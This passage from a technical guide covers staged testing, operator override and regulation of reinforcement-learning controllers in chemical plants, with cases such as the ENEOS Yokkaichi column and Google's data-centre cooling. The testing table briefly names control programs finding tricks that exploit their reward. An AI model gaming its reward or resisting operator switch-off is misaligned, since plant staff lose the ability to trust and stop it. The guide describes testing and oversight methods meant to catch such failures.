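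Operators need scheduled manual practice. If each of the five shift teams runs the column by hand for an hour a month, each team gets 12 practice sessions a year in addition to its one real takeover. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control on every shift, with simulator practice where that was impractical. Practice on the plant reduces efficiency somewhat and should take place in steady conditions, so operators still need the simulator to practise handling pump failures and start-ups.

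Drills should include faults in the AI. An instructor can freeze the program during an upset, give it a false level reading, or have it make a plausible but wrong recommendation. Timing each step then provides measured figures to replace the invented ones in the takeover budget. The company should be cautious about drawing conclusions from a few successes. A team that handles 20 drills without an error could still have a true failure rate as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, which is worse than the 10% that HSE typically assumes for an operator's response to an alarm.

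Staffing has to allow for several programs failing together. Suppose one operator supervises three columns, and a network fault stops all three programs. Six of the 13 minutes in the takeover budget are her own work before anyone reaches the pump, so three takeovers need 18 minutes of her attention before the last field operator can act safely on her decision. Twelve minutes of warning would be too short even if the field operators responded instantly. At Texas City, a single control-room operator was running three units during the start-up. A company that uses AI to justify fewer operators should base staffing levels on simultaneous failures, or arrange for a second trained person who can arrive in time.

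Abbas and colleagues propose software that uses plant data and the operator's actions to predict whether the operator will cope, then suggests manual action or automatic recovery. It might help during an overload, but it would also take over some of the difficult recoveries that operators learn from, so the company would have to replace that experience with more drills.

Finally, the operator needs permission to switch the program off when she has doubts, without first proving that it is wrong. If she has to call a manager, the call adds to the time she needs to take over. The company should put this authority in writing, have supervisors exercise it during drills, and keep switch-off counts out of individual performance reviews. Engineers still need to ask for the reason afterwards, because frequent switch-offs may point to a poor program, a confusing screen or a lack of training. A mistaken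 switch-off makes the plant less efficient for a few hours, but blaming the operator for it may make the next one wait too long before switching the program off.

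## Testing in stages, from simulator to closed loop

Engineers test a control program in stages to find out whether it is good enough to run, because limits and trained operators only reduce the harm a bad program can do. Each stage gives the program more influence over the plant. In a simulator, engineers can try thousands of faults without risk, but the results depend on how accurately the simulator models the plant. Closed-loop tests show how the program performs on the real plant, but only under the conditions that occur during the test.

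The table sets out six stages for the program that controls the column's bottom level. The figures are examples, and a company should write down its own figures before each stage begins, because a team that has seen the results may choose a threshold the program already meets.

| Stage | Entry | Exit | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Validated simulator and a written list of tests | The program handles every listed fault or hands over in time | Instability, bad responses to faults, tricks that exploit the reward | Errors in the simulator itself |
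| Replay of past data | Records from all seasons, including known incidents | No unexplained command in a year of records | Crashes on bad data, strange commands during past incidents | How the plant would have responded to other actions |
| Shadow mode | A live data connection that cannot write to the plant | 30 days with 99.9% of calculations on time, and an explanation for every large disagreement with operators | Late data, missed deadlines, the present condition of the sensors | How the plant would have responded to other actions |
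| Advisory mode | Trained operators and a screen that shows reasons | Six months, with every rejected recommendation explained | The plant's response to accepted recommendations | The effect of rejected ones, and of acting every minute |
| Time-limited closed loop | Limits, fallback and off switch tested on the plant, with engineers on call | The planned period completed with no demand on the SIS and no unexplained takeover | Behaviour without an operator filtering the commands | Rare faults and other seasons |
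| Routine use | Formal approval for a stated operating envelope | None, but a change in the program or plant sends it back | Slow changes and less common faults | Faults that have not yet happened |

A program that misses a criterion goes back to an earlier stage. So does one that engineers have changed, because its earlier results came from a different version. Repeating the simulator and replay tests for a retrained policy takes fairly little effort, but repeating advisory mode takes another six months, so it is better to find problems early.

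### Simulator tests with disturbances and sensor faults

The simulator tests should begin with ordinary disturbances, such as the 8% rise in inflow used earlier, then add faults. Engineers can make the level sensor freeze, drift, become noisy, report late or stop reporting. They can also make a valve stick or combine a sensor fault with a feed change.

Suppose the level reading freezes at the middle of the band just as the inflow rises from 1.00 to 1.05 m³ a minute. A program that relies on the reading leaves the outflow at 1.00, and the real level reaches its upper limit in an hour. Software that estimates the level from the flows could switch the program off when the estimate and the reading differ by 0.5 m. With perfect meters, the switch-off comes after 30 minutes. If an error in the feed meter shifts the estimate by 0.2 m an hour, it comes after 25 to 38 minutes, which is still in time.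 But the same meter error would cause a false switch-off every two and a half hours in normal running unless something corrected the estimate. The simulator lets engineers find this conflict before it affects operators.

These tests are designed to expose weaknesses, so they contain far more faults than normal operation does. The program's failure rate in them therefore doesn't show how often it would fail on the plant. To estimate that, engineers need a separate set of tests in which each kind of case appears as often as in real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls these frequencies the operational profile. If the level sensor freezes once in five years, stress tests might include a freeze in every tenth run, but most simulated years of operation should include none.

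### Why replay cannot show the effect of different actions

Replay feeds stored measurements to the program and records the commands it would have sent. At ten milliseconds per decision, a year of one-minute decisions (525,600 in total) takes about an hour and a half to run. Engineers can see whether missing values crash the program, whether it ever commands a flow outside the allowed limits, and what it would have done during a past feed pump failure.

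Replaying recorded data doesn't show what the program's commands would have achieved. Suppose the recorded level was 0.5 m above the middle and the operators left the outflow unchanged at 1.00 m³ a minute, while the program would have raised the outflow to 1.03 m³ a minute. After ten minutes, the real level would have been 0.1 m lower than the recorded one. But the replay still uses the recorded level, so the program keeps commanding more outflow. An engineer might conclude that the program overreacts, even if its first change would have been enough.

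For the level, she can correct the record with the liquid balance:

h_new = h_recorded − Σ (u_new − u_recorded) / 3

The sum runs over the minutes since the two flows began to differ. This works because the column's base is a simple tank. But a different steam flow would also change temperatures, purities and the amount of liquid reaching the base, and correcting for these changes would require a model of the whole column. The replay would then be another simulation, and its accuracy would depend on that model.

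Statisticians have methods for estimating how a new policy would have performed from the records of an old one, which they call off-policy evaluation. A common method weights each recorded reward r by how much more likely the new policy was to choose the recorded action a in situation s:

estimate = (1/n) Σ r_i · π_new(a_i|s_i) / π_old(a_i|s_i)

Suppose that in 100 similar situations the operators raised the outflow by 1% ninety times and by 2% ten times. For a program that always chooses 2%, the ten matching records each get a weight of 10 and the rest get zero, so the estimate relies on ten cases. For a program that always chooses 3%, every record gets a weight of zero. The estimate is then zero however the program would have performed, and because the level program's rewards are penalties, zero would be a perfect score.

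The method therefore works only if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take, a condition that *DOLCE* (2025) calls overlap. Without overlap, the records contain no information about the results of those actions, as *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) explains. Plants often fail to meet this condition completely, because a PID loop or a fixed set of rules always gives the same response to the same inputs and history. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats such deterministic records as a harder problem than ordinary lack of overlap. It uses data from other settings, which helps only if they resemble the plant.

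Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem in two large buildings. They had less than a year of records from a rule-based controller that had often taken the same actions throughout. Their neural network learned to predict energy use from temperatures and other measurements. It scored well on the records, but its predictions often didn't depend on the actions, so it would have been of little use for choosing between them. The team found the fault by varying the actions and watching the predictions, and wrote tests for how the predictions should change. A similar test for the column would check that the predicted level falls whenever the outflow rises.

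### From shadow mode to closed loop

Shadow mode has the same limitation as replay, because operators still choose every action, but it adds the live connection. This can reveal problems that the archive may have hidden, such as late calculations, server restarts, and sensors that somebody takes out of service without telling the project team. Over 30 days the level program makes 43,200 calculations, and a 99.9% on-time target allows 43 of them to be late.

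A program with a memory can also produce unrealistic outputs in shadow mode. If operators hold the level slightly above the program's target, an integral term keeps growing because none of its corrections reaches the plant. After a day, the program's recommended outflow may be absurd. Engineers have to give the program the actual outflow as its previous output, or the shadow test will mostly measure this buildup.

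Advisory mode is the first stage in which the plant responds to the program's choices, but only to those the operator accepts. Suppose the program makes a recommendation every 15 minutes for six months, about 17,500 in all, and operators reject 1%. The accepted recommendations may all have worked well only because operators rejected the 175 that would have caused trouble. In closed loop, commands like those go straight to the plant. The team should therefore ask why the operator rejected each recommendation and run the rejected ones in the simulator.

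The advisory program also has to work more slowly than the closed-loop version, because no operator can enter a new flow every minute for a whole shift. A program that acts every minute can respond to sensor noise that an operator entering a value every 15 minutes would never have passed on. The first closed-loop runs should therefore be short, on a steady feed, with an engineer in the control room.

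The trial should also measure the benefit. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their program and the existing controller for three months in each building. They discarded the two hours after each change, when the previous controller still influenced the result, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. On a column that takes four hours to settle, the same method would discard a sixth of each day. That loss is reasonable because it allows the two controllers to be compared under much the same weather and feed.

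### Two valves at Yokkaichi

A distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan went through most of these stages. It separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The chemical company JSR owned it until April 2022, when ENEOS took over the business, which became ENEOS Materials. Operators had to keep the column's level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce steam use. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article. The plant had tried to automate the valves with its existing control software, but rain and sudden temperature changes kept forcing operators to step in.

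JSR and Yokogawa began the project in August 2020. They built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and trained a policy on it with FKDPP, Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning method. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers checked the policy on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it did when problems had occurred. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they returned to training.

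For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The engineers checked stability, product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. The companies' accounts do not include the share of recommendations that operators accepted, which would have helped other plants judge how thoroughly the policy was tested.

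The policy then controlled both valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited its commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, reported that no one took manual control and that the plant made no off-specification product.

The operators were less calm than that record suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Although these operators had been through the advisory period, they had evidently not seen everything the policy would do in closed loop. The calls also suggest that they were unsure of their authority to switch the AI off.

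The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. In March 2023 the companies announced that the plant had formally adopted the system. Sakura said in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model. Staff say it keeps the level within 5% either side of the target, and they would like to narrow that to about 2%.

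The companies say the AI cut steam use and the related CO₂ emissions by about 40% compared with manual control. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not cover the whole plant's consumption. The CO₂ saving follows from the steam saving and is not separate evidence of success. The companies have not reported a comparison on alternate days or against a newly tuned MPC. A simpler controller might therefore have achieved some of the saving, although the plant's earlier attempts at automation had failed.

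Yokogawa's accounts also differ on which control model ran after the shutdown. Its customer story describes a new version that started in April 2022, while its 2023 announcement cites as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns or use "model" in different senses. If the model was replaced, the hours run on the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

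### Other routes to closed loop

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa divided the work by section of the plant. The acid gas removal unit uses an amine solution to absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, then heats the solution with steam to release them. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated FKDPP agents now control the unit. Engineers first trained the agents on a simulator. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes this training as testing how the agents responded to process disturbances and behaved near operating limits. The engineers then introduced the agents in three phases until the agents controlled the core process.

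Starting with one section limits the damage from an early mistake, but each new agent changes the conditions for those already running. If one agent saves steam by circulating less amine, another may have to compensate, and nobody sees how they behave together on the plant until both are running. The earlier phases therefore only partly test the finished system. Neither account mentions a period in which operators entered the agents' recommendations.

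Yokogawa reports initial results of 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions. It does not state the baseline or the measurement period, and the detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

Evonik is moving more slowly. According to Talwaria's *Siemens & Evonik Partner on Chemical Automation*, its agreement with Siemens includes finding pilot plants for feasibility studies. Evonik has not yet made the planned move from advisory mode to closed loop that it described to Chemical Processing, but two of its other projects show what the early stages look like. In Singapore, Evonik and Imubit (2026) have started an advisory pilot to help staff judge how long a catalyst will last. They are setting performance baselines alongside it and will decide on any further deployment after reviewing the results.

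Evonik Oxeno, Evonik's C4 chemicals business, uses models in live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The models draw on more than a million precomputed simulations and recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports, from a study by Evonik researchers, that daily steam use on a column that separates 1-butene fell by an average of 6% after operators received the recommendations on a dashboard in late 2024. Operators still review the recommendations, and automatic transfer to the control system is in development. The steam savings suggest that a company can benefit from advisory mode without moving to closed-loop control.

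Google's data centres are an older example of the move from advice to automatic control. From 2016 an AI system recommended settings for cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to apply them. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that this stage saved around 40% of cooling energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google then let the system act directly every five minutes, because operators complained that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out.

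Automatic control saved 12% at first and about 30% after nine months. Google had confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting lower savings in return for safety. The local control system checked every command against its own limits, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. The 40% and 30% figures may have different baselines, so the gap between them only roughly indicates the savings given up for safety.

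| Case | Position relative to the plant | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials column | Closed loop since 2022 | About 40% less steam | Manual control |
| Fadhili acid gas removal | Closed loop, under evaluation in October 2025 | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Not stated |
| Evonik Oxeno 1-butene column | Advisory since late 2024 | 6% less steam | The period before the dashboard |
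| Google data centres, 2018 | Closed loop | 12%, rising to about 30%, better cooling efficiency | Past performance |
| Two buildings, Luo and colleagues | Closed-loop trials of three months | 9% and 13% less energy | A tuned rule-based controller on alternate days |

Among the closed-loop trials with a stated baseline, those with the strictest comparison had the smallest energy savings. The plants are too different to prove that the comparison is the reason, but a buyer who hears of a 40% saving should ask what the old controller was and whether anyone had tuned it. The building trials also cover a limited period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because there is no public primary source on the type of controller.

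### What failure-free running proves

A long run without failure is reassuring, but it proves less than people tend to expect. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in a time T is

P(0) = e^(−λT)

Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

The 840 hours at Yokkaichi are 0.096 of a year. With no failures in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/0.096, or about 31 failures a year.

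| Running time without failure | 95% upper bound on failures a year |
|---|---|
| 35 days (840 hours) | 31 |
| 1 year | 3 |
| 4 years | 0.75 |
| 34 years (300,000 hours) | 0.09, or 1 in 100,000 hours |

Even if the policy failed 31 times a year, which is unlikely, it would have about a one in 20 chance of passing a 35-day trial without a failure. Four years of running is much stronger evidence. Plant staff told Yokogawa that the current model was 100% reliable, and their record is consistent with that, but also with one failure every 16 months.

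Under IEC 61511, the lowest dangerous failure rate a company may assume for an ordinary control system is one in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate from running time alone would take about 34 years on one column. Ten columns running the same program could demonstrate it in 3.4 years if they operate under different conditions. If all ten are fed from the same tank, they provide much less evidence.

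The calculation assumes that neither the program nor the plant changes. If ENEOS Materials installed a new version of the program in April 2022, the 840 hours apply only to the previous version. Only hours in closed loop count, so if shutdowns and manual operation took up 10% of the four years, the bound rises from 0.75 to 0.83.

The conditions during the run must also represent those to come. The 35-day trial took place in January and February, so it could not reveal a fault that appears only in summer heat. Most hours on a steady column are nearly identical, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. If a disturbance that really tests the program arrives once a week, the 35 days contain only five tests. If the program passes all five, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing the next one is 45%. After four years, or about 208 tests without a failure, the bound falls to 1.4%.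 *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to check how far a claimed confidence level depends on treating tests as independent.

Finally, someone has to define what counts as a failure and notice every one. An operator who switches the program off because it is behaving oddly may have prevented a failure or interrupted a sound manoeuvre. Counting one unclear event in four years as a failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.75 to about 1.2 a year. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends using the least favourable reading when the record is uncertain, and the same caution suits a plant. The company should decide before the trial whether takeovers, interlock actions and off-specification product count as failures.

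### What simulation and stress tests can add

Simulated tests can supply the numbers that running time can't. If each test succeeds or fails independently, n tests without failure show with confidence C that the probability of failure is below p when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) calculates that showing a failure probability below one in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million failure-free tests. Showing 90% reliability with 90% confidence takes 22. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 may suffice, but by the same calculation 14 tests give only 77% confidence, so stopping there requires further assumptions about the system.

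Simulation is most useful for faults that are rare on the plant. The yearly failure rate from one kind of fault is

failures a year = faults a year × probability that the program fails when the fault occurs

Plant records can show how often a fault occurs, and simulator tests can estimate how likely the program is to fail when it does. Suppose the level sensor freezes once in five years, or 0.2 times a year. If the program handles 300 varied simulated freezes without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the probability of failure per freeze, or 0.002 failures a year from this cause. Four years of operation on the plant would probably include at most one freeze.

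The result depends on the simulator responding as the plant would. If engineers think there is a 5% chance that the simulator misses a way a freeze could make the program fail, they can't claim a rate much below 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 failures a year, however many runs they add. The sum over known faults also leaves out faults nobody thought of. Only the evidence from running on the plant includes those.

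Good evidence from earlier stages also makes running time more persuasive. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes combining the confidence gained from development work with a record of failure-free operation. Suppose reviews and simulator tests leave a 50% chance that the program has no serious fault, and that a faulty program would fail twice a year. After T years without failure, the probability that it is free of such faults is

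0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · e^(−2T))

The 35-day trial raises it only from 50% to 55%, while four years raise it to 99.97%. But if a faulty program would fail only once in ten years, four years raise it only to 60%. Engineers should therefore concentrate their simulated tests on rare faults, which are less likely than frequent ones to appear during operation.

Operators can also test some rare events on the plant. For example, when the column is steady and an engineer is present, an operator can disconnect the level signal from the program while the ordinary controller still receives it. The program should switch itself off, and the ordinary controller should take over without upsetting the column. If each of the five shift teams does this once a month, that makes 60 tests a year. Sixty successes would show with 95% confidence that this handover fails less than 5% of the time.

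## Rules and standards that apply

Besides testing a program, the company has to know which rules govern its use. Some are laws, which regulators can enforce. Expert committees also write consensus standards, which bind a company only where a law, permit or contract calls for them. Government agencies publish voluntary advice as well. A project team that treats all three alike may spend months on a voluntary document and overlook a legal duty.

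| Document | Force | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-safety law, such as the EU's Seveso III Directive | Binding | The operating company |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | The AI's provider and the company that uses it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | The manufacturer, or a company that substantially modifies a machine |
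| IEC 61511, on safety instrumented systems | Consensus standard | Companies that a law, permit or contract holds to it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety | Information | Nobody |
| Guidance from CISA and partner agencies | Voluntary advice | Nobody |

### Plant-safety law and its regulators

The duties that matter most to a chemical plant predate current AI and apply whatever software the plant uses. The Seveso III Directive requires companies that hold large quantities of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. Britain's COMAH regulations impose much the same duty. In the United States, the process safety management standard requires employers to analyse the hazards of the processes it covers, write operating procedures and train staff. All three also require companies to manage changes to the plant.

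If a new optimiser quadruples the demands on the column's pressure trip, as in the earlier example, the company has to deal with the added risk whether the optimiser is a neural network or a spreadsheet. The European and British texts call the company the "operator", but plants use that word for control-room staff, so a contract that gives duties to "the operator" should define the term.

Nuclear regulators have published more specific views on AI. In 2024 the regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States issued joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The principles cover both the autonomy of an AI system and the consequences if it fails. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already set out four levels of use, from AI that gives people insight to fully autonomous operation, and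 it expected closer scrutiny of more autonomous systems.

These documents are principles and plans that do not bind chemical plants, but it is still useful for a plant to consider consequences together with autonomy. An advisory program that diagnoses a loss of cooling may deserve more scrutiny than a closed-loop program that trims a tank level, because an operator who follows a wrong diagnosis may have no time to recover.

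Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies existing law to AI. That law sets goals and lets companies choose the technology. HSE expects companies to assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to use controls to reduce those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Japan's guideline on AI in plant safety is advisory.

### When the EU AI Act treats plant AI as high-risk

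The AI Act applies to systems that infer their outputs from inputs, so it covers a learned policy but not a PID loop whose rules people wrote in full. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. A plant's AI can count as high-risk because of where the company uses it or because it is part of a regulated product.

The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not include chemical production or oil refining, so an optimiser that saves steam in a chemical plant is not high-risk under it. A utility's optimiser is high-risk under this entry only if it is intended as a safety component.

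As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding on its own, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as those that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure.

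The two descriptions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a waterworks uses AI to choose pump speeds that lower its electricity bill. The program controls the supply but was not built to protect it, so it is probably not a safety component under the recital's description. But it may be one under the second half of the definition if a wrong speed could burst a main. An independent pressure trip would strengthen the argument that a failure of the program endangers nobody, though it would not settle the question.

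The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act, so a company in this position should use the current wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every addition and deletion. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

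Annex I of the EU AI Act lists product laws. An AI system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product and the system is either that product or a safety component of it. The 2024 list included laws on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in process plants. A learned model inside a column's pressure trip could therefore be high-risk even though the steam optimiser on the same column is not.

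| AI system | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steam optimiser on a chemical plant's column, with a separate pressure trip | Not high-risk | Annex III does not list chemical production, and the optimiser is not part of the trip |
| Learned model inside that trip | Possibly high-risk under Annex I | The trip may be a safety component of pressure equipment |
| Leak detector that closes valves in a town's gas network | High-risk under Annex III | It protects people in the supply of gas |
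| Pump-speed optimiser at a waterworks | Depends on the case | A failure may or may not endanger people or property |

### Duties of the provider and the user

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its supplier, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The degree of oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The Act does not require an operator to approve every command, so a high-risk system may run in closed loop if people can supervise and stop it.

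The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. At ENEOS Materials, operators were unsure of their authority and phoned during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the AI. The Act did not apply to that plant in Japan, but a European utility that left its operators equally unsure would have trouble showing that it had met the oversight duty.

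An operating company also becomes the provider if it builds a high-risk system for its own use, substantially modifies one it has bought, or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. Suppose a gas utility buys software that finds early signs of wear in its valves, then connects the output to an emergency shut-off. This turns a maintenance tool into a safety component, so the utility would take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and conformity assessment.

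The AI Act's duty on AI literacy applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations using AI must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, whereas the earlier text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. A chemical company whose steam optimiser is not high-risk therefore still has to consider what its operators know about the program.

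### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. According to the recitals, the delay is due to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are still missing.

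If a private utility starts using a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to that system only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a utility might install a leak detector in June 2027 and retrain it in 2029. The utility can argue that the design is the same if retraining only updates the parameters for new sensors, but that argument is much weaker if the new version also closes valves by itself. The utility should keep a record of the original design, because without it nobody can show how much has changed.

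The delay does not postpone plant-safety law, so a utility that closes the loop in 2027 must still control the risks when it does so.

### AI in machines

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. It covers assemblies with a drive system and moving parts, such as compressors and centrifuges. A distillation column has no such parts, though its pumps do, so the regulation is unlikely to cover an optimiser that only sends setpoints to the column's controllers. It is more likely to cover a learned function that a manufacturer builds into a compressor to stop it before it injures someone.

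The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to machines with such systems built in. This wording clearly fits a model that continues to learn in use, but it is a poorer fit for one that engineers train once and then freeze. A manufacturer should therefore settle with an assessor whether the requirement applies before designing the component.

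A company that adds AI to an existing machine can become responsible for the manufacturer's duties. This can happen if the manufacturer did not foresee the change and the machine needs further protection because the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk. For example, a program that runs an old compressor faster than its manufacturer intended may require a new guard or trip.

The Digital Omnibus changed both this regulation and the AI Act, as its full title shows (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). A supplier therefore can't rely on the AI Act's 2024 text to work out how the two laws divide responsibility for AI in a machine.

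### AI and the safety function

European law classifies a system partly by its product or sector. Functional-safety engineers start from its relation to the safety function. In TR 5469, the technical report cited earlier for its switching mechanisms, ISO/IEC distinguish three uses of AI:

- inside a safety function, such as a learned model that decides when to close the steam valve;
- in control of equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, such as a steam optimiser on a column with a conventional trip;
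- as a tool for designing and developing safety functions, such as software that drafts the trip logic.

Mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI when the report appeared in 2024, and some forbade it. The report therefore gives an example classification based on how engineers use the AI and how well they can show that its technology has the properties safety requires.

The usage levels run from A to D. The column examples in the table are illustrations.

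| Level | Use | Example on the column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety system, where AI can make the function's decision automatically | A learned model that trips the steam |
| A2 | In a safety system, without automatic decisions by the AI | Diagnosis of a sticking trip valve |
| B1 | Only in developing the safety system, where the resulting function can decide automatically | Software that drafts the trip logic |
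| B2 | Only in developing the safety system, where the resulting function cannot decide automatically | Software that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A steam optimiser that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | A program that summarises shift notes on a separate network |

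The technology classes run from I to III. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology meets those standards only partly, but engineers can identify further methods, such as additional testing, to close the gap. For Class III technology, no known methods are sufficient. One program can contain components from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

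The technology class and the usage level together give a rough idea of what a project needs. According to ISO/IEC (2024), existing safety concepts are enough for Class I technology at every level and for all three classes at level D. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs an additional set of requirements, and no suitable set was known for Class III technology when the report appeared.

ISO/IEC's own example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. An optimiser that does this belongs at level C, although many project teams would like to put theirs at level D because nobody has changed the trip. Putting the optimiser on a separate network does not change its level, because it still affects the trip through the column's pressure. Advisory mode does not change the level either if operators follow the advice and run closer to the limit.

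To reach level D, the team has to show that the optimiser cannot affect the trip. Conventional software could limit the steam so that the pressure stays as far from the trip point as before. The company would give up some of the profit from running the plant harder, but it could then use a network that nobody knows how to certify. If that software shares a faulty pressure sensor with the optimiser, the argument fails.

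The classification also restricts learning to development at levels A1 to C, but allows it to continue during operation at level D. A policy that updates itself every night while it pushes the column towards its pressure limit therefore fits none of the levels. ISO/IEC explain that continuous updates undermine earlier verification because the program's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Repeated training on common conditions can also make the program overlook rare but dangerous ones.

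### The successor to TR 5469

A technical report gives information but sets no requirements. The successor to this one, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes a joint working group of AI and functional-safety experts. The series covers the same three uses and adds the verification of safety functions to the development tools. Part 2 also covers how security threats can affect safety.

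The series is still in preparation. The vote on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, so the text may change. Germany's standards body, DIN, began projects on the other two parts in February 2025. Its *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as a document for use with the applicable functional-safety standards, so a plant would still need IEC 61511, which limits the credit a company can claim for its control system.

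If a supplier describes a product as "compliant with TS 22440" before the specification is published, the claim can only refer to a draft. The buyer should ask which draft, and which requirements the supplier tested.

### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology that is closer to daily plant work. According to its disclaimer, all actions under it are voluntary and it does not override existing legal duties. BP and several network and security suppliers contributed to the guidance, and much of its advice is about protecting against attackers.

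The agencies first ask whether an established method would work instead of AI. If the company does need AI, they recommend testing it in stages. Early tests run on dedicated test equipment, using rough models so that tests can be repeated quickly. Later tests use more realistic systems outside production, including real control hardware connected to a simulation. The company should continue testing on the production system only after these stages. The guidance does not set a number of tests or a duration for any stage.

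It also recommends thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI, for example when the program's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. The company has to choose the numbers. For the column's bottom level, it might switch the program off at once if the flows and the level reading disagree by 0.5 m, because a sensor may have failed. It might allow a week of unsteady control before withdrawing the program for retuning, because unsteadiness mainly costs money.

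The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes measurements out to the AI and the AI has no persistent access to the plant's systems. This prevents an attacker who takes over the AI from using its connection to reach the control system. This design suits a maintenance program that only reads data, or an advisory program whose recommendations an operator enters by hand.

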